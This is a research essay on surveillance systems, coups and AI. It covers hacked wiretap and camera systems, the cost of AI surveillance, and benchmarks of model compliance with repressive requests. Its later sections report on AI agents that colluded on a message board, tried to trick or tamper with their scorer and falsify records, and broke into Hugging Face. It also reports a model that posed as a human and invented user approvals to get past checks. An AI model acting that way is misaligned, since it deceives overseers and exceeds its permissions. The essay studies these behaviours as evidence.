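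No one has traced this whole sequence in a single dataset, and the link between coup attempts and the creation of a secret police is uncertain. In Mehrl and colleagues' analysis, a country's own coup attempts did not predict the creation of a secret police, though failed coups might still matter indirectly by increasing the ruler's personal power. Timoneda's study covers coups that were attempted and failed, whereas surveillance often stops plots before an attempt. A plot that the police expose might give a ruler the same excuse for a purge, but one that officers abandon out of fear would not, because nobody else would know about it.

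Many autocrats control the courts and the vote count, so a coup may be the only serious threat they still face. Researchers would need to count the self-coups that monitoring made possible as carefully as the coups it stopped, in both democracies and dictatorships, to determine whether it prevents more seizures of power than it enables.

None of these datasets contains an AI-enabled coup. Every regime in them could fall if enough of its own people stopped obeying, so the past effect of secret police on coups does not show what would happen if AI replaced those people.

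## Records of monitoring systems that were broken into or changed hands

Foreign spies, a drug cartel and an occupying army have all gained the use of monitoring systems that other people built. Some broke in, while others took over a state and acquired its records. These cases don't fit the assumption behind the statistics on secret police, which is that a surveillance agency works for the ruler who created it.

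### Athens, 2004–05

In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, someone began tapping the mobile phones of about 100 people, including the Greek prime minister, Costas Karamanlis. The intruders used the lawful interception functions of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary depositions and other records.

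A full interception system includes software that copies calls to the police and software that manages warrants, so that an auditor can spot any tap made without a warrant. Vodafone had received the copying software in a routine upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management software, so its exchanges could tap calls but lacked the usual means of noticing an unauthorised tap.

The intruders copied each tapped call to one of 14 other mobile phones, which also received information about the target's location. The targets included the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, senior staff at the ministry of public order and the navy's general staff, as well as peace activists and an employee of the American embassy.

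The tapping lasted about seven months. On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked some text messages. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, investigated the fault and told Vodafone on 4 March that it had found unauthorised software. Vodafone's chief executive had technicians remove it four days later, which probably warned the culprits before the police could locate their phones. Vodafone later lost its access records in an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books for the period.

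Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear which calls the intruders listened to. In 2007 Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible or whether an insider had helped. Greek investigators later traced some of the phones to the American embassy, according to press reports in 2015.

Coup plotters would have wanted to listen to many of the same people. In Seoul in 1979, Chun's group gained an advantage by listening to army commanders for a single night, and whoever tapped the Greek phones could listen to the defence minister for months. Yet Karamanlis stayed in office until 2009, and there is no sign that the intruders wanted to remove him. Fourteen phones could also carry only a few conversations at a time, and someone had to listen to them. Software that transcribes and summarises speech would now remove much of that limit.

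### American wiretap systems

Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to design their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. A hacking group called Salt Typhoon broke into the networks of at least nine major providers, including Verizon and AT&T, according to Gallagher (2026) in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. American officials link the group to the Chinese state. China has denied the accusation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

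The Salt Typhoon hackers stole records of who had called whom, a limited number of private communications, and some of the information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement, according to an FBI notice quoted in Malware News' *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks*. The campaign had gone on for about two years.

Accounts differ on how much the wiretap systems helped the hackers reach politicians' calls. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that access to the networks, including these systems, let the hackers target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. However, the FBI notice lists the private communications separately from the court-order data, and a senior FBI official said the wiretap systems were only one of several targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's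 *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers may therefore have reached the calls through another part of the network. Officials have confirmed that the hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance, but this does not show that they ran their own wiretaps through the system.

It is also unclear whether the intrusion is over. In August 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partners warned that Chinese state hackers were keeping long-term access to networks around the world, in activity that overlapped with Salt Typhoon's (CISA, 2025). These included transport, lodging and military networks, and access to them would help someone combine records of a person's calls with records of their movements. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said Salt Typhoon still posed a broad threat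 (CyberScoop, 2026).

The hack prompted a congressional inquiry, published as *Stranger Pings* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). It found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had a large presence in American networks after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a network belonging to one of the companies appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This does not establish that the company helped the hackers, because internet traffic routinely crosses networks whose owners know nothing about it.

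In November 2026 Gallagher disclosed that CISA had withheld a report it commissioned in 2022, which warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecom networks. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hack. That is possible, but two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had used SS7, an old signalling protocol that was one of the weaknesses in the report, only for some early reconnaissance and not to get in.

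The FBI has also lost control of some of its surveillance data. On 17 February 2026 it began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores records of calls to and from its surveillance targets. The intruder had got in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes the affected networks as those the bureau uses to manage wiretaps. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese link, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

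A list of surveillance targets could be more useful to plotters than the recordings. Plotters who weren't on it would have some reassurance that they could go ahead, while those who were could stop, change phones or, as the Turkish plotters of 2016 reportedly tried to do, act before the police did. A breach that exposes the list therefore makes monitoring less of a deterrent, even if the intruder never listens to a call.

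Nine months later the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of the National Crime Information Center, the database American police use to check for warrants, fugitives and stolen property. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) described the scope as unclear, and Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026) treated the breach as unconfirmed. There was no report that anyone had altered the records. If an intruder could add a false warrant, officers across the country might detain an innocent person, so altering this database could do more immediate harm than copying it.

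### City cameras

In 2018 the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the leader of Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. Someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker, who had watched people entering and leaving the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker then used the official's phone number to obtain his calls and locations. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) made this public.

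According to the audit, the cartel contact described the phone data, and the FBI said that the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people he met. The FBI agent on the case said that the cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses, and in some instances to kill them. The public version doesn't include how many people died, how the hacker reached the cameras or how long he had access. The inspector general was auditing the FBI's defences against surveillance and did not set out to investigate the killings.

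The case shows how little a hacker may need to start with. One official's phone and the cameras along his route were reportedly enough to expose people who had taken care to hide that they knew him. In *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier drew the broader lesson that nobody who builds a surveillance system can control who will use it. That is too sweeping a conclusion to draw from a single case, since many operators do keep outsiders away from their cameras.

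According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry gained access to a server carrying live camera feeds from Jerusalem on 17 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. Six days later, Iran launched a widespread missile attack on the city. ASIS International reports that Israel's cyber chief, Yossi Karadi, said Iranian forces also took control of a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science just before a missile hit the institute. A camera near a target can show an attacker whether a missile landed where it was aimed. Neither account shows that the strikes depended on the cameras.

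The most consequential case involves Tehran's traffic cameras. On 28 February 2026, an American and Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Financial Times, citing two people, reported that Israel had gained access to the cameras years earlier and used them to follow senior officials' bodyguards. The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (2026) adds that the cameras are thought to be part of the system Iran uses to identify protesters. The JC reported that the Israelis compiled files on the schedules of guards and drivers who worked near the street where Khamenei died.

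The Associated Press's own investigation, carried by PBS, also reported that the cameras helped Israel find him and that there had been repeated warnings about the security of Iran's surveillance systems. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* notes that the AP's account relies on two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. People close to an operation may exaggerate their side's skill, and a military that has several ways of locating a leader has reason to publicise the one whose loss would matter least. The claim that Israel used the cameras is credible, but nobody outside the operation can say how much they contributed.

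The Financial Times' sources also said Israel disrupted parts of several phone towers near Khamenei's compound, so that his guards' phones seemed busy when called and they could not receive a warning. If this is accurate, Israel blocked a small group's communications at the decisive moment while leaving the rest of the city's network alone.

Iran's rulers had reason to see the cameras as protection against their own people, but the cameras also recorded the routines of the rulers' guards. A disloyal official with access could have studied those routines too. A monitoring system can therefore make a ruler safer from crowds but easier for a well-placed enemy to find.

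### Dutch registers under German occupation

When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, it gained access to the country's population registers by taking control of the civil service that ran them. The registers recorded each resident's address and religion, and municipalities had kept them since the nineteenth century for ordinary administration.

In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered Jews to register. About 160,000 people did, and the Germans classified roughly 140,000 of them as fully Jewish. Failing to register was risky because officials could compare the forms with the existing registers. The Dutch government had rejected compulsory identity cards shortly before the invasion, but the occupiers introduced one designed by Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who supervised the registers. It was unusually difficult to forge. In Amsterdam, city officials drew a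 map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents.

The Germans and their collaborators murdered about 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands, nearly three quarters of the Jewish population, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), William Seltzer and Margo Anderson treat the Dutch registration system as one reason for the difference. Officials certainly used it to find people for deportation.

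The number of additional deaths caused by the registers is harder to establish. The Netherlands also had a civilian Nazi administration, while Belgium was under military rule for most of the war, and the Dutch police and civil service cooperated extensively. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), Marnix Croes found that survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities. Since all of them had registers, the variation must have other causes, such as how hard the local police searched. The registers probably made a determined search much more effective.

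The records were also difficult to destroy. In March 1943 members of the resistance, dressed as policemen, set fire to Amsterdam's registry. They destroyed only about 15% of the records, and the Germans executed twelve men for the attack.

### Afghan biometric records after August 2021

The American military and the Afghan government spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of Afghans, partly to identify insurgents and partly to stop commanders from claiming pay for soldiers who did not exist. When the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, they took over the ministries that kept many of these records. The Intercept reported within days that the Taliban had also seized American handheld scanners.

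One of the systems contained the payroll records of about half a million soldiers and police officers. MIT Technology Review found that each entry had at least 40 fields, including relatives' names and the elders who had vouched for the recruit. Many people feared that the Taliban would scan travellers at checkpoints and match them against such records.

The best-documented harm involved simpler data than biometrics. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban had killed or forcibly disappeared 47 former members of the security forces in four provinces since taking power. It said the Taliban had used employment records left behind by the old government to identify people. In March 2022 it wrote, more cautiously, that the Taliban might already have used biometric data in some cases. It is reasonable to conclude that inherited files helped the Taliban find people to kill,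 but there is little public evidence that the group systematically matched people's biometrics.

Some of the danger came from data stored on the devices themselves. In 2022 researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought a used American biometric scanner on eBay for $68. Its memory card held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. Anyone who picked up such a device could have found the same kind of data without access to a central database.

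Later leaks may have added less to the danger than people feared. In 2022 a British official accidentally released details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Paul Rimmer, a former deputy head of British defence intelligence, reviewed the risk for the government in 2025 and concluded that the Taliban had already inherited enough data to target people if they wanted to. This conclusion suited the ministry responsible for the leak, but it is consistent with Human Rights Watch's findings about employment records.

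### Can access be limited to one party?

The Athens case appears in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and a dozen other computer security specialists, including Schneier. They were responding to American and British officials who wanted "exceptional access", a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages when the law allowed it. The paper argues that engineers do not know how to build this without making everyone less secure.

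Modern encrypted services often discard the keys to a conversation as soon as it ends, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would mean keeping those keys or some equivalent. It would also add complexity, since each new feature can interact with the others in untested ways, and a feature that must work without the user noticing is especially hard to test. Whoever holds the means of access would become a very valuable target, because one theft could expose a whole population.

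A company that opens its service to the American police will also face demands for the same access from every other country where it does business, including countries whose courts do not restrain the police. Even if no one ever broke in, the company would have to decide which governments deserved access.

The Athens case supports the concern about complexity, since Vodafone ended up with the ability to tap calls but not the tool for detecting misuse. The FBI breach supports the concern about valuable targets. The camera cases are weaker evidence for the paper's argument, because poor security on ordinary connected devices, rather than special police access, could explain them.

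Law enforcement officials reply that no system is perfectly secure and that the relevant question is how much risk lawful access adds. In a July 2019 speech, William Barr, then the US attorney general, compared a world in which consumers have 99% protection and the police get 80% of the access they want with one in which consumers have 99.5% protection and the police get none. He thought society should clearly choose the first. He also pointed out that companies already keep, and manage to protect, privileged access to their customers' devices so they can update software.

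In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ suggested that a messaging company could silently add the police to a suspect's conversation. The company would not have to weaken the encryption or keep a master key, and investigators would need its help each time. Critics answered that the company's software would need the ability to hide a participant from users, and that anyone who gained control of the company could use it too.

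Both sides of the debate over lawful interception can cite Salt Typhoon. The hackers went after the wiretap systems, as the security specialists would have predicted. But they also stole large numbers of call records that phone companies keep for their own purposes, so abolishing lawful interception would not have kept the networks safe. American courts approve roughly two thousand wiretaps a year, and a fair comparison of risks and benefits has to include the crimes these wiretaps help solve, perhaps including some plots against the government.

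Barr's comparison is less persuasive when the concern is a seizure of power, because it measures protection across all consumers as though each loss counted about the same. In Athens, the intruders tapped only a tiny fraction of Vodafone's customers, but that fraction included the prime minister and much of his cabinet. A risk that is small for the average customer can therefore still be politically serious. This strengthens the case for protecting officials' phones separately, but it doesn't show that every form of lawful interception is too dangerous. No one has counted the interception systems that have operated for years without a breach.

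### Information and force

| Case | How long the captors had access | Who acted on the information |
|---|---|---|
| Athens, 2004–05 | About seven months | Nobody, as far as is known |
| American telecoms | About two years, perhaps longer | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Mexico City, 2018 | Unknown | The cartel's killers, according to an FBI agent |
| Tehran, 2026 | Years, reportedly | The American and Israeli militaries |
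| Netherlands, 1940–45 | Five years | German and Dutch police and officials |
| Afghanistan, from 2021 | Since the Taliban took Kabul | Taliban forces |

No one in these cases gained control of a government by capturing a monitoring system. Germany already controlled the Netherlands when it used the registers against Jews, and the Taliban acquired the payroll files by winning the war. In the other cases, intruders obtained information about people they had chosen to target, and where deaths followed, the killers already had their own weapons and organisation. Khamenei's death removed the most powerful man in Iran, but it did not give Israel command of Iranian officials or soldiers.

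Only the Germans and the Taliban gained the obedience of the people who worked with the records, and they did so by taking over the state. The reported disruption of phones in Tehran is a partial exception, since Israel could interfere with the guards' calls without any Iranian official's cooperation. Automating more enforcement would create more such exceptions, and AI is making intrusion easier.

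None of these intruders captured a government, but that is weaker evidence than it may seem, because few of them wanted to. Foreign intelligence services usually prefer to keep listening, and the cartel wanted to silence witnesses. A domestic plotter with the same access to the Greek defence minister's calls would have used it differently, and would have had officers who might follow him. He would also be more likely to have authorised access, and so less likely to appear in a record of break-ins.

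## Tests and incidents involving AI systems

A stolen or inherited database is useful only to people who can search it, and for most of the twentieth century searching one took a large staff. AI systems can now do much of the reading, and they have become good at breaking into computers. Tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on whether these systems would help someone seize power or turn against their own operators, though this is harder to establish.

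### The price of reading everyone's messages

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of roughly 16 million, or one for every 180 people. It also ran about 180,000 informers. A rough calculation shows how much of that work software could now do.

If a million people each send 100 messages a day, and each message is 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), they produce 3 billion tokens a day. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so reading every message once would cost $30,000 a day. If the model also reads 500 tokens of instructions and writes a 20-token verdict for each person each day, the total is $36,000 a day, or about $13 per person per year. Smaller models cost much less and could do most of the sorting.

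For comparison, the table assumes that a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

| People watched | Human readers needed | AI cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 army officers | 94 | $180 |
| 1 million | 18,750 | $36,000 |
| 16 million | 300,000 | $576,000 |

A modern government with East Germany's population could read everyone's messages for about $210 million a year. The Stasi could not have read that many messages even if all its employees had done nothing else, so it had to choose whom to watch.

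The smallest group matters most for coups. A ruler who wants to watch his officers saves little money by using AI, because any secret police can find 94 readers. But AI helps him keep the surveillance secret, since 94 readers would know whom he was watching and might tell someone. A security chief plotting against the ruler gains the same secrecy if he wants to follow a few dozen commanders without his own staff noticing.

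The estimate assumes that the operator already has readable messages, but many services encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. To read those, a government would have to take them from people's phones or make the company change its software. Phone companies do hold call records and locations that they can read, which is one reason hackers target them. The estimate also leaves out in-person conversations, which careful plotters prefer.

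Investigating false alarms could cost more than the reading. Suppose 100 of the million people really are plotting, and the software correctly flags 90% of plotters but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. If each check took an investigator a day, checking them all would take about 46 investigators a year. A second AI could do the initial check, but it might well make the same mistakes, such as flagging a joke. A ruler who only wants to frighten people may not mind the errors, although Capozza's argument about indiscriminate terror suggests that he should.

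Finally, the price of a search does not include the cost of arresting anyone. In Seoul in 2024, the counterintelligence commander reportedly wanted 200 investigators from other agencies to arrest about 14 people, and a cheaper search would not have provided any of those investigators.

### What police and intelligence services do with it

Governments have begun to use AI for surveillance work. Anthropic has found cases of state surveillance with Claude, and in February 2025 OpenAI discovered that accounts it linked to China were using ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was meant to find human rights protests and pass the results to the Chinese authorities (Hussain, 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*). The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. OpenAI banned the accounts, though the operators could presumably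 have done the same work with a model running on their own computers.

Governments have used older systems to screen large populations for security threats. SKYNET, an NSA programme, analysed the phone records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. Wrongly flagging even one person in a thousand would have affected 55,000 people. In China's Xinjiang region, a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform checks people's behaviour for supposed signs of instability. Hussain cites reports that the authorities sometimes intervene based on uncertain predictions.

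Some surveillance systems are used to punish people as well as monitor them. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras at a major intersection recognised him without a police officer having to find him, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

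In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including Flock's number plate cameras and London's facial recognition vans. They found several features that help authoritarian rule in both democracies and autocracies, such as police use of data that officials had collected for administration, and operators who skipped the checks meant to provide human oversight. They had expected such features to differ sharply between the two kinds of government.

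That last finding weakens the assumption behind many safeguards that a person in the process will notice an improper instruction and can refuse it. An operator who approves whatever the software recommends adds little protection. But Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English, and people usually document such systems because something has gone wrong. Six cases chosen this way can't show how common careless oversight is.

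### Breaking into systems

AI could also help a plotter with no lawful access to monitoring systems hack into them. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unsure how much the model improved on existing tools for finding flaws. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, rated their overall hacking ability above that of any model the company had released before September.

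The number of known flaws has grown too. By mid-November 2026, public records had more than 100,000 new entries for the year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, or around 1,400. That share is much the same as before, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled as well. These figures include flaws that defenders found and fixed, so they do not show that the average system has become easier to enter.

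In one reported attack, someone used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into Mexican government systems and copy data on more than 100 million people, the kind of records that a monitoring system holds. A report that Hussain quotes describes the tool as "planning and executing most of the sophisticated campaign itself", though Hussain cautions that it is still unclear how much of the work the AI did. If the account is right, an intrusion on the scale of a national register no longer requires a large team. There is no report that anyone gained the ability to change the records or give orders through the systems.

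Models from late 2025 rarely refused cybersecurity tasks aimed at American infrastructure. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models on 20 such tasks, five times each. Six models refused at most 5% of the time, including three that never refused. The researchers judged that a model had behaved as it should in only 18 of the 800 attempts. Some of the compliance is understandable, because the hardest tasks involved reconnaissance and planning a test of a system's security, which legitimate security consultants also do. The test did not cover the separate filters that come with newer models and block many hacking requests.

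### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent attacks a practice program and retrieves a hidden code, called a flag, as proof of success. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sealed-off environment, but several hundred of them attacked Hugging Face.

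OpenAI let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible by legitimate means set up a message board on an internal server that other agents could reach. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them a way to cheat on every task.

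The agents then worried that an automatic scorer would catch them. ExploitGym's published materials gave them grounds for this worry, but the agents were mistaken about how OpenAI was scoring them. Agents that had improperly seen a flag considered themselves "poisoned" and expected to fail. Some volunteered to end their runs early so the others could learn how the scorer reacted. Others looked for ways to falsify records of what they had done.

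The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. One agent found login credentials for the platform and later devised a way to make its servers return unrelated files. Hundreds of other agents joined within hours. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said the agents were after solutions to the exercises, which they meant to steal. The investigators read the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked and found that the most common goal was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents did seek solutions, and others sought credentials or computing resources that the group could share.

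The agents were trying to score well on a test, not to take power. Nothing in the investigators' summary suggests that they had plans for afterwards or sought authority over anyone. According to Greenblatt, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. They were misaligned, but their unintended aim was narrow. At least one agent judged the attack to be malicious and did not take part.

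Several of the agents' actions would nonetheless be useful in a takeover. They found one another, divided the work, obtained access that nobody had given them and tried to corrupt the evidence their overseers would rely on. A human conspiracy of that size would be hard to keep secret. If each of 700 members had a 2% chance of discovery, the plot would have less than one chance in a million of staying secret. The agents collaborated for days even though their written reasoning was in OpenAI's own logs. Detection depended on someone reading the logs in time, and software can now produce them much faster than people can read them.

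The investigators had the same difficulty. They relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5% of the agents' activity. In one case, the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that this failure was deliberate. But in Bostrom's panopticon, AI software decides what human officers see, so an analyst that is too lenient towards other AI systems could hide a good deal from them, even if not deliberately.

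The investigation was also limited. According to the opening of the full report, which beSpacific reposted, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't question or test it, and the agreed scope covered little beyond that one week. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and that the compromise of its own computers continued after 13 July. The motives in the transcripts may therefore not explain everything the agents did.

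The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar cases, in which agents left their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The July attack was therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one model, though ExploitGym's instructions to hack and its many tasks that were impossible to solve as intended probably encouraged it.

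### Whether AI systems help with repression

A person who wants to use AI to seize power needs AI systems that will do the work. Few published tests concern coups specifically, but several from 2025 and 2026 cover surveillance, repression and the pursuit of power more broadly. Their results seem to contradict one another.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of historical authoritarians, such as building a mass surveillance system or using customer data to find a company's critics. The requests took six forms, from a plain demand to a routine programming job. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the plain demands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

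In the programming jobs, by contrast, all five models complied almost every time. Hall gave them existing software that was plainly built for an authoritarian purpose and asked for a small technical improvement. GPT-5.4 fixed a fault in a social credit database without questioning what it was for. Claude Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Among the few exceptions, Opus 4.6 did one other job but flagged a significant concern, and it refused outright to improve a tool for identifying and disrupting dissidents.

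Hussain tested the free version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 and found much more compliance with direct requests. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55, and with 8 more after Hussain added a standard phrase designed to get round its safeguards. It also helped with 40 of a separate set of 55 requests disguised as fiction, research or official work. Across both sets, it helped with 80% of requests about planning surveillance infrastructure and 44% of those about disinformation and censorship, the lowest share of any category. When asked about software for suppressing protests, it first declined, then described in general terms how such a system would identify organisers.

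The two tests differ mainly in their requests. Hall's plain demands were openly authoritarian, while many of Hussain's could have come from a building manager or a transport authority, such as a request for the layout of a camera network. Hussain also chose requests to show the range of possible answers, so 33 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance. An automated grader that scores how specific and convincing an answer is gave Hussain's results an average of 38 out of 100, which is much less alarming than the compliance rate. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), an earlier test that includes surveillance and political sabotage, avoids some of the ambiguity of Hussain's requests by using only requests whose harmful purpose is obvious, but these are also easier for a model to recognise and refuse.

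Together, the tests suggest that leading models refuse when a user states a repressive purpose, but mostly help when the purpose is unstated or left in the background. This is a problem for anyone counting on AI to resist a seizure of power, because a competent plotter is unlikely to state that purpose. An AI system that maintains a watchlist or speeds up a database search is in a similar position to the soldiers who carried out the Valkyrie orders in 1944. Hall's results suggest that it would seldom ask what the work was for.

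Advice on installing cameras adds little for a president, who already has engineers and suppliers who know how to do it. A small group outside government would gain more from the advice but would have nowhere to put the cameras. For both, it matters more whether an AI already working inside an enforcement system would carry out an unlawful instruction, such as one to block the phones of 40 members of parliament. None of these tests covers that directly, though the programming jobs come closest.

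*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) put 576 requests about power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the victim was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

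The models helped with nearly three in five requests to take power from a society. That figure should be interpreted with care because the requests didn't specify how the user would take power, so a model could help by suggesting an election campaign. Martorell and colleagues also counted partial help as help and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have led to more refusals. The trend is more informative than the overall rate. Models became more cautious as more people stood to lose power, but they didn't refuse unrelated sensitive requests more often when those involved more people.

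Differences between models may matter more than any average. Average refusal rates in PowerBench ranged from about 1% to 35%. In a later run of Hall's test on 20 models, reported in *The Alignment Tax*, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download and run privately, refused none. A plotter can choose whichever model refuses least among those good enough for the job, so refusals by the most capable models protect a country only when the job requires one of them. Sorting messages doesn't require such a model, though planning a coup with few human helpers, as in Forethought's scenarios, probably would.

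Companies can train models to do better on these tests. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic had begun using his scenarios to train and evaluate Claude, and that Claude's results had continued to improve. He also wants future scenarios kept secret, since a model trained on the published ones may have learned to recognise the test. Anthropic's version covers coup planning, self-coups, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance by governments, which makes it one of the few regular tests that explicitly include seizures of power.

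### Refusals that protect the wrong side

More refusals by AI systems would not always make a seizure of power harder. People resisting one also need to organise, translate, write leaflets and get round official restrictions, and an AI system that refuses to help them gives an advantage to whoever controls the government.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models requests that were identical except for the country. Models developed in China refused much more often when the political activity was in China than when it was abroad or in an invented place. Whether a request would help people act together affected their refusals more than whether it criticised the government, and they often refused even requests involving peaceful pro-government rallies. This resembles the priorities of Chinese censors, who tolerate some complaints but move quickly against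 anything that could bring a crowd together. It also fits Singh's account of coups as coordination games.

Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether regulation, training data or the developers' caution caused the difference. If the restrictions are built into the model and not just the company's website, every copy will have them, including copies that people use in other countries.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people evade rules, even rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. An officer asking how to avoid carrying out a junta's order would be making this kind of request. A model cannot easily tell that officer from one who wants to avoid a lawful order, and a government that has just seized power will insist that its orders are lawful. Judges disagreed about the expanded SAVE system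 even with months to consider it, so a model probably couldn't settle such questions in seconds.

### People using AI and AI acting for itself

Research at Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model follows a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. Almost all the refusal tests measure harmful compliance, so they mainly concern people who might use AI to seize power. The Hugging Face attack falls under agentic misalignment, since no user had asked for it. A model could avoid one problem and still be prone to the other. The agents in July disobeyed their instructions in order to cheat, which is weak evidence about whether they would have helped a dictator who asked.

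When Martorell and colleagues rewrote PowerBench's requests to come from an AI agent instead of a person, the odds that a model would refuse to help take power roughly doubled. If this holds in practice, a misaligned AI would have some difficulty recruiting other AI systems, though it could lie about being an AI. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model claimed to be human. A second AI agent had declined to post a code review because no human had approved it, so Fable 5.1 started another agent and told it, "I am [human user name] and this is my instruction". An automatic check blocked the command.

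In another case, a program required the user's explicit approval before deleting some work, and Fable 5.1 invented a quotation from the user giving it. Anthropic found behaviour of this general kind, working around restrictions to complete a task, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and found no sign of a long-term plan to evade oversight. That rate is very low for an office assistant, but at the same rate, an enforcement system making a million decisions a day could produce up to 100 invented approvals or other evasions daily, each of which might stop someone's payment or journey.

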